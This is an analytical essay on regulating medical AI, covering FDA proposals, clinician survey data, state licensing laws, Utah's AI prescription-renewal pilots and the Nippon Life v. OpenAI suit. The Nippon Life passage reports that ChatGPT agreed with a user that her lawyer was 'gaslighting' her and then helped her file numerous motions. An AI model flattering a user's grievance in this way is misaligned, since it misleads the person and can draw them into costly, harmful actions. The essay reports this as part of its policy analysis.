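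Innolitics is enthusiastic about this, and its author proposed something similar to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring can detect failures that no one predicted, including those that appear when the supplier of the underlying model changes it without warning. The argument is good, although Innolitics sells help with these applications and would benefit if more companies applied.

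The drawback is that monitoring finds errors after patients have been exposed to them. This matters less for a device that explains test results slightly badly, because its errors are frequent enough to show up in a sample and usually do little harm. It matters much more for an insulin adviser that fails rarely but dangerously. A clinician who reviews the conversation a month later is too late to help the patient, and a small sample may not include the case. Relying on monitoring therefore seems most suitable for functions low on the FDA's grid, but the functions that approval holds back most are high on it.

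The FDA may also lack the power to do this. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. If a company gets onto the market with weaker evidence, the FDA would need a way to make it meet its obligations afterwards.

### Files on foundation models

The voluntary files on foundation models, which the paper calls master files, could contain confidential information such as where the training data came from, known failures in health care and a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could cite a file without seeing it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a drug company buying capsules from a supplier that may not want to reveal how it makes them, although the FDA needs to know.

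A file would save device makers some work, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A large AI company may also have little reason to submit one, since medical devices are presumably a small part of its business and it can already sell the same model to doctors for general use without telling the FDA anything. The FDA seems aware of this, since it refers in the paper to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

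### Which functions are devices at all?

The grid applies only to devices. According to Covington, the FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the generative AI functions now in use in health care may fall outside the focus of its oversight, but doesn't specify which. The agency says the same about AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own.

As a result, a general-purpose chatbot could give a patient detailed advice about insulin, which the FDA considers risky, and never appear on the grid. If a start-up built the same function for diabetics and described it honestly, its product would be near the top. Nothing in the paper would reduce this difference, and it could grow if the FDA asked for more evidence about devices without settling what counts as a device.

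A clear answer may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but that the key guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy developed through individual decisions. For example, the first predetermined change control plans date from 2020, two years before Congress authorised them. UpDoc could also shape policy, because other companies can now cite it as a predicate.

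### What the commenters wanted

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, which describes the advice as widely varied.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two dimensions in principle but wants clearer criteria, with worked examples, for placing a device on them. It worries that a small difference in how a company describes a product could lead to a very different regulatory burden, which would encourage companies to design around the boundaries. It also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before assessing its risk, and not to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it. The last point is fair, since a tool that prepares a patient for next week's appointment is clearly safer than one that tells them to change their medication tonight, although the FDA's concern about patients who can't check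 the output applies to some extent to both.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors were more concerned with responsibility. They argued that developers should answer for the safety and performance of their devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which is close to what the FDA had already proposed.

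Industry could object to a trade of less testing before sale for more monitoring afterward. In comments on an earlier FDA consultation, which closed in December 2025, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" ones could harm both safety and innovation, according to Healthcare Dive. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that, after a 2024 meeting on generative AI, AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its approval routes. Device makers would presumably welcome reduced testing, but the FDA has much less reason to offer it if they resist extra monitoring.

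### What approval delayed and what it left alone

The case that approval slows AI is strongest for software that sets treatment. UpDoc's maker had a conversational model and a plausible use for it, but the product it got cleared is one in which the model plays no part in deciding the dose. Innolitics's advice to its clients suggests that other companies will make the same choice.

The evidence for patient-facing products is decent but more mixed. RecovryAI has had to seek permission for a kind of conversation that general-purpose chatbots hold every day, and Woebot's founder blamed the FDA's requirements for its closure. Yet UpDoc, which also talks to patients, won clearance in under three months, so a patient-facing product can win clearance quickly if it does very little on its own.

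The evidence is weakest for fully autonomous products, because none of the products here was an AI doctor that was ready for patients and lacked only FDA approval. The approval requirement surely discourages companies from building one, but unreliable models and cautious hospitals would too.

Approval had almost no effect on access to the general-purpose models themselves. Doctors and patients could ask these models about insulin the entire time UpDoc was preparing its application.

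## What clinicians do with general-purpose models

A 2024 poll by Fierce Healthcare, a trade publication, and Sermo, a social network for physicians, found that 76% of respondents used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Scott Alexander cited this figure as evidence that AI had already reached high-stakes medicine. But only a little over 100 physicians took part, and according to the American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024), the poll was open only to those who already used general-purpose models.

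The 76% is therefore a share of users, not of all doctors. In Britain, about one general practitioner (GP) in five had used generative AI at the time. If the same was true of the physicians Sermo was trying to reach, 76% of users would be about 15% of all physicians. Others left out the restriction to users when they repeated the result, as in Outsource Accelerator's *76% of physicians rely on ChatGPT for clinical decisions*.

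The poll is more useful as evidence of what users did. More than 60% checked drug interactions, more than half got help with diagnosis, and 97% said they vetted the answers in some way. Larger surveys have since measured how many doctors use AI at all. Some now report rates above 76%, but their definitions of use differ widely.

### Who counts as a user

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which gives the detailed results, covered 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of the 1,342 who answered a question about which of 17 uses of AI they currently incorporated into their practice, 72% chose at least one. The 81% figure also includes the 9% who weren't sure which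 AI tools their practice offered.

Physicians could not give that answer in 2023, so the fair comparison is between 38% and 72%, not quite double. This comparison is still inexact because the AMA has since lengthened its list of uses and begun to include some incomplete questionnaires.

The AMA also asked physicians what they used AI for, but not which products they used. A physician counts as a user if software translates for patients or drafts visit notes. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Three kinds of paperwork followed, at 28% to 30%. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12%, and some of that may be approved software that reads scans.

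British surveys are more helpful because they ask specifically about generative AI. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,004 GPs between 7 and 26 January 2026 for *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* and found that 522 (52%) used generative AI in clinical practice. The figure was 20% in the 2024 survey in the same series, *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, and 25% in January 2025, as *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence* reports. Most of the growth therefore occurred between January 2025 and January 2026.

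These surveys define use broadly. *Fifth of GPs using AI despite lack of guidance*, in Clinical Services Journal, reports that the 2024 survey counted any GP who had ever used a chatbot for any aspect of clinical practice. A GP who had drafted one referral letter as an experiment therefore counted the same as one who asked a chatbot about every patient.

The recruitment method may also inflate the result. Blease and colleagues used Doctors.net.uk, an online network for doctors, which offered a £7.50 shopping voucher and closed the survey once about 1,000 GPs had completed it. Only 12% of the GPs who logged in while it was open opened the survey. Doctors who use such a site and choose to answer questions about AI are probably more comfortable with technology than most doctors. But the researchers recruited in much the same way every year, so the doubling is more credible than the 52% figure.

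A different sample gave a similar result for 2025. That summer the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed its members, and 28% of those who answered its questions on AI used AI tools at work. The college's *GP Voice Survey 2025 Findings Report* gives a response rate of only 4.95%, so this is weak confirmation, but it makes it less likely that the 25% was peculiar to one website's sample.

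Much of what doctors call AI is note-taking. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 British GPs used an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes it up. Another 23% had used one in the past. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, published the same year, only 21% of all the GPs who responded used generative AI to write notes during consultations. Some of the difference may be due to GPs taking up scribes between the surveys, but a questionnaire about scribes also tends to attract people who have an opinion about them.

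In surveys, more clinicians report having used AI tools than report using them for work. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Chatbots in Genetic Counseling Practice*, 76.5% of 217 genetic counsellors and students had used a general chatbot, but 36.4% had used one in clinical work. *How AI is revolutionizing clinician workflows* reports that in a 2025 survey of 2,206 doctors and nurses in 109 countries by the publisher Elsevier, 76% had used an AI tool and 48% had used one for work, up from 26% a year earlier.

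The best available figures on regular use come from Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, which reports that 74% of doctors used AI at work at least weekly in 2026, up from 38% in 2025. Wolters Kluwer has an interest in showing that demand is growing quickly, because it owns UpToDate, a medical reference service that now has AI search. Still, weekly use is a much stricter measure than having ever tried a chatbot, and the timing of the rise matches the British surveys.

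### ChatGPT or a medical tool?

Doctors with a clinical question can ask a general-purpose model or a purpose-built product such as OpenEvidence, and it is not clear which they prefer.

In August and September 2025, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues surveyed a department of 70 hospitalists at a large teaching hospital in Atlanta (*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, 2026). Hospitalists care for patients admitted to hospital, and this group included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Of the 54 who answered, 36 used AI. Their main tool was OpenEvidence for 28, ChatGPT for four, the medical product ClinicalKey AI for two, and Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for one each.

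The hospital neither endorsed nor blocked any of these tools, so Bagla and colleagues take the result as a sign that clinicians prefer tools built for medicine when they can choose for themselves. That is plausible, since OpenEvidence is free and cites its sources. But they asked only which tool people used most often, so a hospitalist who looked things up in OpenEvidence every day and had ChatGPT write letters every evening might appear only as an OpenEvidence user. The respondents also worked in one department, where a few enthusiasts could have persuaded the rest.

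A survey of similar size from the same year gave the opposite result. *Physician Perceptions of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* covers 52 physicians in a hospital system in the northeastern United States. Of these, 71% used at least one AI tool, most often ChatGPT. The researchers took whoever was available and relied partly on participants to recruit others. Neither survey is a good guide to what American doctors in general prefer.

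ChatGPT has its biggest lead in a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in the US, Britain, Canada, China, Germany, France and Italy. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that 92% used generative AI in clinical practice. Use of ChatGPT was 83%, compared with 50% for Gemini, 36% for OpenEvidence and 32% for UpToDate's AI search. The 83% could include clinician versions of ChatGPT as well as the public one.

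EMARKETER, a market research firm, wrote up the survey as advice for drug companies on marketing to doctors. It doesn't name who ran the survey, explain how they found the physicians or break the results down by country. The missing breakdown makes the tools hard to compare, because OpenEvidence is aimed at medical professionals in the United States and its 36% depends heavily on how many of the 1,165 physicians were American. OpenEvidence could be the most popular tool among the Americans and still come third overall.

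OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use it every day, according to the American Medical Association's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*. This looks too high, because 39% of physicians in the AMA's survey used AI from any company, at any frequency, to summarise research or standards of care. Both figures could be right only if practically all of those physicians used OpenEvidence daily, or if many doctors used it daily without counting that as summarising research. OpenEvidence may well have grown since January, but even the Atlanta hospitalists, many of whom had adopted it, mostly used AI for a small part of their work.

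British GPs favour general-purpose tools. Of the 522 users in the January 2026 survey, 351 used ChatGPT, 242 used Heidi Health (a scribe) and 124 used Copilot. ChatGPT users made up 35% of all the GPs who responded.

The choice of tool matters a lot for the quality of the answers, but less for the effect of approval. OpenEvidence probably needs no clearance to answer ordinary clinical questions, so the Atlanta hospitalists who chose a medical tool over ChatGPT had not necessarily chosen one that a regulator had reviewed. Of the 18 who didn't use AI, 14 preferred other resources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. Seven doubted AI's accuracy, and seven said the hospital had not provided or endorsed it. The questionnaire had a space for other reasons, but nobody used it to mention FDA approval.

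### Looking things up, drafting and deciding

*Physician Use of Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) classifies 106,942 queries that 989 physicians typed into a website between August 2023 and April 2024. The website, run by a company in Xiamen, China, gave physicians free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most surveys, by contrast, rely on doctors' memories of what they asked.

Medical research accounted for 60% of the queries, mainly writing and editing, translation, and help with statistics. About a quarter of the queries had nothing to do with health care, including requests for recipes and poems. Clinical practice made up only 12%, and more than half of that was basic medical science, such as how the body's handling of iron relates to a form of cell death. The other 5,821 clinical practice queries were about clinical medicine, drugs and surgical techniques. They made up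 about 5% of the total, or six per physician in seven and a half months, and many may not have concerned a particular patient.

This is the most direct evidence of what doctors type into chatbots. It suggests that a doctor can use a chatbot heavily and hardly ever ask it about treatment, but I would not treat this evidence as typical.

Nearly half of the 989 people were under 25, so many were probably students or trainees. Translation was the second-largest category of use, which would be unlikely in a study of English-speaking doctors. The models are also very old now.

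Qiu and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been wary of sharing patient information with an outside website, and that typing out a full medical history takes too long. The logs can't confirm either explanation. Clinical questions were 26% of the queries from phones and 11% of those from computers, which fits the idea that the setting matters, since doctors have phones with them on the ward and usually write papers at a computer.

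British GPs use AI more for paperwork than for reasoning. Among surveyed GPs who used AI in January 2026, 51% had it write letters, 41% used it for notes during consultations, 28% for differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and 27% for treatment options. The 28% who used it for differential diagnosis were 14% of all GPs surveyed. A year earlier, the figures were 27% of a much smaller group of users and about 7% of all GPs. The share of all GPs who consult AI about a diagnosis therefore roughly doubled because more GPs use AI, while the share among users barely changed.

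Among users, 47% of locums, who fill in at other doctors' practices, asked about differential diagnosis, compared with 21% of partners, who own practices. Partners were more likely to use AI for letters and notes. The users included only 66 locums, and Blease and colleagues could not adjust for age. The difference may arise because locums are less likely to have a scribe set up by the practice or a familiar colleague next door to ask.

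The 36 users at the Atlanta hospital mostly used AI for clinical reasoning. Of these, 31 asked for possible diagnoses, 31 asked about tests or treatments, and 26 used it to help confirm a diagnosis they already suspected. The questionnaire did not list writing notes as a task, so the results probably understate the use of AI for paperwork.

Only 11 of these 36 hospitalists asked AI for possible diagnoses more than a quarter of the time. But the question did not make clear whether that meant a quarter of all patients or a quarter of the patients whose diagnosis was in doubt. A hospitalist with few puzzling cases could have consulted AI about every one of them and still truthfully answered "rarely".

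None of this shows whether the answers changed what happened to patients. The seven-country survey comes closest. In it, 12% of the physicians said AI influenced their clinical decisions significantly, and 61% said it did so to some degree. "To some degree" could mean that a chatbot reminded a doctor to check a patient's kidney function or confirmed a plan the doctor would have followed anyway. Even so, these responses suggest that doctors use AI for more than correspondence.

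### Why Swedish doctors turned to ChatGPT

Petersson and colleagues collected written answers from 357 Swedish physicians between December 2023 and January 2024. The questionnaire ended early for anyone who didn't use AI at work, so it can't be used to estimate how common AI use was. It asked about AI in general, and the researchers noticed only while coding the answers that many described tools no employer had authorised, mostly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices.

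One physician entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, without identifying details, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Others asked about rare conditions or symptoms they could not interpret. One found that ChatGPT worked better in English than in Swedish. Another gave it complicated radiology reports and had it write letters that patients could understand. Several programmed their own tools, which brings a doctor closer to being a manufacturer under EU device law than asking a question does.

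The physicians wanted to save time, to find knowledge that was hard to get elsewhere, and to make up for what their hospitals' systems lacked. Some were just curious. Among other things, they worried that younger colleagues would rely on AI and never build up their own clinical experience. They don't seem to have thought much about formal approval. When they described the administrative tools they wanted, none said whether those tools should be officially approved.

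Petersson and colleagues conclude that doctors turn to unauthorised AI because approved and integrated tools are missing. That would be displacement if regulation had kept those tools away. The doctors' answers show that they felt a gap, but not that regulation caused it. In early 2024 ChatGPT was barely a year old and there were few medical products of comparable ability for anyone to approve, so even a hospital not subject to device law might have had nothing better to offer.

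### Tools that the employer supplies

The Swedish doctors used ChatGPT without their employers' authorisation. Much AI use is now authorised. *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports that in the Royal College of General Practitioners' 2025 survey, 13% of GPs used tools their practice provided, 11% used tools they had obtained themselves and 4% used both.

A tool that a GP obtained independently may still be authorised, since GP partners own their practices and can presumably give themselves permission. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, which analyses the same survey, found that 15% of GPs under 35 had brought their own tools to work, compared with 8% of those aged 55 or over. Tools provided by the practice were more common among GPs aged 45 to 54 than among the youngest.

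In the January 2025 survey, 95% of GPs reported no formal training in generative AI, and few had guidance from their employers, according to Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025). American employers seem more involved. A year later, 73% of physicians in the AMA's survey had received at least some AI training, most often from their employer, though few said they had received a lot.

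Employers and individual doctors tend to want different things from AI. Health systems have mostly bought software for imaging, sepsis alerts and notes, while the Atlanta hospitalists, left to themselves, asked clinical questions. Blease and colleagues point out that NHS guidance on buying AI in England has also concentrated on scribes. An employer can measure the hours a scribe saves more easily than the benefit of a better list of possible diagnoses, and a hospital may feel more responsible for a bad list if it supplied the tool.

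American hospitals have begun introducing generative AI products that lack approval for medical use. In *Doctors Are Worried About AI. They Use It Anyway*, an essay published in The Atlantic in June 2026, a pathologist describes an email from a medical centre's administrators announcing an "AI-powered clinical reasoning tool". The pathologist had lost count of the generative AI products the centre had introduced in recent years. The FDA had approved none of them for medical use. The centre did not rush into every new technology, as the pathologist still carried a pager and regularly sent faxes.

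The essay is one doctor's account, but it includes a second example. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, discovered that the hospital was using AI to draft messages to patients on his behalf. Some of the drafts were "completely absurd". A spokesperson replied that using the tools was voluntary and a physician had to approve anything they wrote.

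According to the pathologist, most of the generative AI that doctors use seems to meet the criteria of the decision-support exemption. Drafting a routine message is probably not a medical function at all. So "not approved by the FDA" often means that approval wasn't required, not that hospitals are ignoring the regulator. A hospital can then introduce such a tool as fast as its own lawyers, budget and technicians allow.

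This weakens Alexander's assumption that curious doctors would lead adoption while hospitals held back. By 2026 some hospitals were urging their doctors to use AI, with little more than a generic warning that it can make mistakes. That warning may not be enough. The essay cites a randomised trial in NEJM AI in which deliberately wrong AI output easily misled doctors. This is a reason to doubt the 97% in the Sermo poll who said they vetted the answers.

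Some hospitals build their own tools. Healthcare Tech News (2026) reports that Stanford Health Care developed an AI agent to write discharge summaries, and that it reduced burnout in a ten-week trial with 11 hospitalists at one hospital. Informal use of a product can also become sanctioned use. The Atlanta hospitalists found OpenEvidence without their employer's help, and the company now also offers to connect it to hospitals' patient records.

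The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, is funding an AI tool for heart conditions that is meant to go through full FDA authorisation and eventually treat patients without a doctor's involvement. Rodman approves of the project but expects it to take years, during which many other products will reach doctors with little scrutiny.

In the AMA's survey, 71% of doctors were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using AI tools that their institution had not supplied, compared with 42% when using tools that it had supplied. For doctors who use AI informally, their employer's approval may matter more than a regulator's.

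### Stricter and looser countries

If device rules held back this kind of use, one would expect less of it in the EU than in the US, because the EU has no decision-support exemption for software that helps with diagnosis. The available figures allow only a rough comparison. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 paper on errors in AI-written clinical documents, cites a survey in the German state of Saxony in which 45% of GPs used some form of AI. HIT Consultant reports results from Elsevier's 2025 survey for several countries.

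| Place | Survey | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American Medical Association, 2026 | Physicians with at least one listed use of AI | 72% |
| United Kingdom | Blease and colleagues, 2026 | GPs using generative AI in clinical practice | 52% |
| Saxony, Germany | Survey cited in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* | GPs using some form of AI | 45% |
| Japan | Elsevier, 2025, in HIT Consultant | Clinicians using AI for work | 47% |
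| India | Elsevier, 2025, in HIT Consultant | Clinicians using AI for work | 41% |
| United Kingdom | Elsevier, 2025, in HIT Consultant | Clinicians using AI for work | 34% |

The order at the top is consistent with stricter rules reducing use, but the American figure covers all specialties and all kinds of AI, while the British one covers only GPs' use of generative AI. Britain's two figures differ by 18 points because the surveys took place in different years and asked different people. The 20-point gap between the US and Britain is hard to interpret when two surveys of one country can differ by nearly as much.

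Elsevier's figures are more comparable because they all come from the same question. They put Britain well below the average of 48%, and HIT Consultant describes British clinicians as more sceptical about the benefits of AI and less likely to use it for clinical decisions. So countries differ in their doctors' attitudes as well as their laws.

Physicians in China faced a different barrier. During the study by Qiu and colleagues, they had limited access to the leading models for all uses, not just medical ones, and the website in Xiamen gave them a way around this limit. The Swedish doctors, who worked under EU device law, could open ChatGPT on their own phones.

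The 2025 survey of British GPs used the same questions at the same time across the UK. According to the Nuffield Trust, 31% of GPs in England used AI, 28% in Wales, 20% in Scotland and 9% in Northern Ireland. Scotland has the same device rules as England, yet its GPs were much less likely to use AI. The EU's stricter device rules, which only Northern Ireland follows, may therefore not be the reason for its low figure.

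## What professional licences do and do not restrict

Nearly all the clinicians in these surveys work under a professional licence. Under a licensing system, only qualified people may perform certain acts, such as diagnosing a disease, prescribing a drug or representing a client in court. The state can fine or prosecute anyone else who performs them. The acts that members of a profession may perform are called its scope of practice.

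A doctor who asks a chatbot about a rash has not delegated a task reserved for licence holders, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis. A company that offers the chatbot's diagnosis directly to patients is in a much weaker legal position, because no licence holder makes the diagnosis.

### Duties of the licence holder

Professional guidance in medicine and law permits the use of AI and holds the user responsible for the result. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the care and should be able to give reasons for following its recommendation. The American Bar Association, the largest association of US lawyers, said in a formal opinion the same year that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, must check its output as closely as the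 task requires, and must supervise colleagues who use it. Under the opinion, they also need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into some tools.

These duties take time, roughly in proportion to the risk, but they don't require anyone to wait for a regulator. A lawyer has to look up each case that a chatbot cites and can skip that step when the chatbot only shortens an email.

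Utah officials seem to agree. In slides for a state board, the state's AI office lists OpenEvidence, the literature tool popular with the Atlanta hospitalists, among the "benefits available now" (State of Utah). In the same slides, the office lists unlicensed practice among the policy questions it still has to examine.

### Therapy and impersonation

Illinois enacted *Public Act 104-0054* (Illinois General Assembly) in August 2025 to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". According to the state licensing department's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), nobody may use AI to make therapeutic decisions, but licensed professionals may use it for administration and supplementary support.

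Unusually, the act also restricts what licence holders do with AI. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025), a therapist may not use AI to make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved, or detect emotions or mental states. A therapist may still ask a chatbot to draft a treatment plan. The rule on emotions has no exception for review, so a therapist who asks a chatbot whether a client's messages sound depressed may be breaking the law, although a friend of the client could presumably ask the same question legally.

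The act exempts self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". It is unclear whether a ChatGPT conversation counts, but a general-purpose model at least doesn't purport to be a therapist. As with device law, a company that honestly describes its product as therapy takes on more legal risk than one that makes no such claim. The department can fine violators up to $10,000 (IDFPR, 2025) and relies on public complaints to find them. Particle News' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois until it was clearer how to comply. These users could still open a general-purpose chatbot, so this looks like displacement caused by a licensing law.

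California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It forbids AI products from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A chatbot that stops calling itself a doctor can comply without changing its advice. New York legislators have advanced a bill that would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals (*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*). PYMNTS describes a New York bill that would bar chatbots from giving "substantive" medical or legal responses. Such a rule would matter much more than a ban on impersonation, because it would restrict what a general-purpose model may tell anyone, whatever its maker claims.

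### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has experimented with letting software renew prescriptions, an act reserved for licensed professionals. In January 2026 the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, an AI company, as long as Doctronic followed a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

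To use the chatbot in Utah's AI prescription pilot, a patient confirms living in the state, picks one of about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, 2026, in *Who renews your prescription?*). The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database and then either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor (Constantin, 2026, in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). It may continue a treatment for up to 90 days, but only if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It can't change the treatment or supply controlled drugs.

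Doctors still reviewed every request at the start of Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, although news reports said the AI was working without them. Doctronic's doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Up to that point, doctors were still doing the prescribing, which is reserved for licensed professionals, so the early results show only how well the software predicted their decisions.

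In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Doctronic has publicly cited the 97%, but that figure is generous because second doctors reviewed only cases where the first had hesitated, which could only raise it. All of these doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in about three in ten of them.

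Few people have used the service. Between January and September it received 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, according to data from the public radio station KUER cited by Nonalgorithmic. That is eight or nine requests a day in a state of about 3.5 million people. The share completed is far below 72%, probably because the two figures count different things. Although Utah removed the legal barrier for this task, most patients apparently went on renewing their prescriptions as before.

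The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live, and in April it recommended immediate suspension. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill because doses, side effects and drug interactions change, and that without reassessment a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board describes well how renewals ought to work, though a busy doctor may approve one with much less thought. The head of the American Medical Association objected more broadly, telling Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without physician oversight put patients at risk.

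The state declined to stop the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the plan before launch. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but an outside test had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the state had no robust evidence of benefit (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

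Utah then approved more pilots. The company Legion is allowed to renew some psychiatric prescriptions, but its AI must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy (Utah Department of Commerce). By October, Nolla and August AI also had pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

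In November the state published a draft law that would turn these exceptions into a system. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) sets out its three classes:

- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and nothing clinical happens until a licensed provider decides.
- A directive system carries out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a provider has reviewed it.
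- An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes "without meaningful review".

Under the draft, only assistive systems could operate without a special agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated each output for the particular patient before it reached them. Checking a sample of outputs, or checking them afterwards, would not be enough, so Doctronic's later phases would still need an agreement.

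Review by a clinician who has too many outputs to check, or too little time, doesn't count either. If an ordinary hospital supplied a diagnostic tool as an assistant but gave its doctors thirty seconds per patient to check its output, a regulator might conclude that the hospital was really running an autonomous system.

### The FDA and the competence of software

States license doctors, so it is debatable whether a federal agency may test software as though it were a doctor. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested assessing generative AI devices somewhat as medical boards assess clinicians. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and worry about confusion between regulators.

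The objection seems weak for software that a company sells as a device. The FDA already has authority over such software, and comparing it with a doctor is one way to check whether it is safe. The law that keeps the FDA out of medical practice protects practitioners, and software is not normally a practitioner.

If a state passed the Cicero Institute's model bill for licensing AI companies as health care providers, a licensed company could argue that the FDA was interfering with its practice of medicine. A court would then have to decide whether Congress meant to protect software companies as well as doctors.

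For now, an FDA clearance doesn't override a state law that reserves prescribing to people. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* expects state rules on the practice of medicine to help keep clinical AI in a supporting role, even after the FDA cleared UpDoc, the insulin app. The maker of an autonomous product may therefore need permission from the FDA and then from each state.

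### Did ChatGPT practise law?

Rules against the unauthorised practice of law reserve legal representation and advice to lawyers. Not every state has always had such rules, and in 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, as Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. In Illinois, by contrast, the Supreme Court rejected a brief in 1841 that a litigant's unlicensed agent had signed, to protect litigants from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". Later in the century, corporations began to compete with lawyers for legal work, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers.

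These rules exempt people who represent themselves, but not a friend who advises them. The exemption has become important because many self-represented litigants now use chatbots. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of their court filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

Graciela Dela Torre was one of them. The insurer Nippon Life says she settled a disability claim in January 2024 and wanted to reopen it a year later. Her lawyer told her the agreement ruled this out. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and the chatbot agreed. She dismissed her lawyers and, with ChatGPT's help, filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to the complaint (ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*). When the court refused to reopen the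 case, she sued Nippon.

Nippon then sued OpenAI, claiming it had interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practised law without a licence. Nippon wants $10.3 million in damages and a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving legal advice to individuals (AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* describes the case as one of the first to accuse an AI company directly of unauthorised practice. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). The case was still pending in October.

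OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, but also as a system that predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon alleges. Kalish accuses the company of trying to benefit from two conflicting descriptions. This is a little unfair, because a tool can be useful in court without intending anything. But the argument about intent applies mainly to the claims of interference and abuse of process. It is much weaker against the licensing claim, which depends on whether anyone practised law at all. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and trained it to behave as it did.

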